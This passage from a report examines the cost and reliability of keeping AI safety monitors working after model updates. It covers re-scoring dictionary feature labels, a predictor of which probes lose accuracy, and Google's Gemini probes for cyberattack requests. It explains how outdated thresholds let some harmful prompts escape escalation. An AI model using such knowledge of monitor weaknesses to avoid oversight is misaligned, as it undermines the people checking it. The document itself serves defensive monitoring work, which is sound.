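If the processor in the earlier estimate costs $2 an hour, training the dictionary costs about $60. Scoring the labels at $0.083 each would cost about $11,000, far more than training even if training were ten times slower than estimated. Continuing the old dictionary's training instead would cost less than a dollar, but this would reduce the total only slightly if the developer wants to score every label.

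Some features may also fire too rarely in the chosen text to label. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary, 15% of features never fired on the web text that Paulo and colleagues mainly used, compared with 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data. For Mistral-7B, collecting activations on 10 million tokens would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly more than continuing the dictionary's training.

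Scoring a random sample of features costs much less than scoring every feature. With a sample of 600, a developer can estimate the share of labels that still work to within about four percentage points. Scoring each feature's old label on both checkpoints and a new label on the updated one would cost about $150 at $0.083 per score, plus $6 for the new labels. Sampling can't identify which labels outside the sample are wrong, so a developer who uses particular features for monitoring should score all of those as well.

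The Boltz-1 study tested another way to save money, judging only features that reappear in independently trained dictionaries. This reduced the estimated cost for the full dictionary from $420 to $43, but in a trial on 141 features it also reduced the number of discoveries from about 17 to nine. The method requires at least one extra dictionary. It also leaves out many features that may still be useful, because dictionaries for the same model differ with their random starting values.

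### Predicting which probes to check first

Developers can also limit how many probes they test. Duan built a predictor that ranks probes by how much AUC they are likely to lose, without running them on the updated model. Its inputs include the type of update, the monitored property, the layer and the probe's original performance. Other inputs describe the geometry of the original activations, such as the distance between the two classes' averages.

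Duan compared several standard machine-learning methods with eight lookup tables, each of which predicts the average loss of similar combinations, such as all privacy probes after the same update. To test whether the predictions hold for new cases, Duan left out one group at a time, trained on the rest and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUC for the omitted group.

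| Left out of training | Number of groups | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 12 | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitored property | 4 | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 2 | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 6 | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had defined success as a gain of 0.05 in at least two of the four tests. The predictor met that criterion, but it gained less than 0.05 on a model it had not seen. That test matters most to a developer who wants to use the predictor on a different model. It is also the weakest of the four, because Duan had only two models and each predictor could learn from just one.

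The gains for new updates and new families are probably overstated. When Duan left out an unmerged LoRA update, its merged version was still in the training data. That version was a near-copy, since 98% of the combinations with a big drop under either version had one under both. The predictor could learn from it, but a lookup table organised by update could not use it. Leaving out both versions together would be a fairer test.

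When only 30% of the combinations could be checked, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than a comparison method. Duan doesn't specify whether that method was random selection or a lookup table. Random selection would find 30% of the big drops on average, so a gain of 38 points over it would mean finding about 68%. A perfect ranking would find 98%, because almost a third of the combinations had a big drop, slightly more than could be checked.

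A simple rule that flags harmfulness and privacy probes on fine-tuned models might do about as well. These made up a third of the combinations and had 74 to 76% of the big drops. The rule has the advantage of hindsight, because it is based on the same results it is tested on. But it suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing which properties are fragile and knowing that fine-tuning does more damage than quantisation.

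The number of combinations is also a poor measure of how much compute checking takes. Duan's 2,520 combinations came from 21 pairs of model and update, each tested with four sets of prompts, six layers and five training samples. One pass over a set of prompts can supply the activations for every layer and training sample, so 84 passes would cover every combination. Skipping a single layer therefore saves almost no compute. A developer has to skip a whole set of prompts to avoid a pass, and even that saves little when each set has a few hundred short prompts.

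Prediction is more useful when each check needs new labels or human review, as it does for probes that monitor the model's responses. The predictor doesn't help with alarm thresholds, because Duan trained it to predict losses in AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

Duan recommends re-testing probes after any fine-tuning, spot-checking them after quantisation, and using the predictor only to decide which to test first. Merged and unmerged LoRA gave nearly identical results, so a developer who has tested one version probably doesn't need a full test of the other.

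### What Google reports about its Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products.

The main attraction of probes is their low running cost. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double serving costs. Their best probes perform about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A classifier that reads only text doesn't depend on the monitored model's activations, so it needs no refitting when that model changes. But refitting a probe now and then costs little compared with running a second model on all traffic.

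Production probes can cost more to refit than estimated earlier. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts raised training costs more than tenfold because the hardware has to move so many activations. If the 5,000 prompts in the Mistral example had 100,000 tokens each, the forward passes alone would take at least 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a third of the number needed for a new dictionary. Kramár and colleagues instead trained on short prompts and designed probes that still work on long ones. They also trained probes from many random starting points and kept the best. A developer would have to repeat this at each refit to get the same quality.

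Google's researchers tried to minimise nine error rates for their Gemini probes, covering harmless and harmful prompts in short, long and multi-turn conversations, existing jailbreaks and automated attacks. None of these rates measures performance on a later version of Gemini, so they don't show whether Google refits its probes, resets their thresholds or does something else when the model's weights change.

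An outdated threshold could also raise the running cost. Kramár and colleagues tested a system in which a probe decides alone if its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and otherwise passes the prompt to a language model. The language model handled about 8% of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone.

Suppose scores on ordinary traffic are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system passes prompts that score between 1.4 and 3 to the language model, which is 8% of traffic. If an update raises every score by 0.5, the share rises to 18%, and the bill for the language model more than doubles. If the update lowers every score by 0.5, the share falls to 3%. The system then costs less to run, but some harmful prompts that the language model would have caught never reach it.
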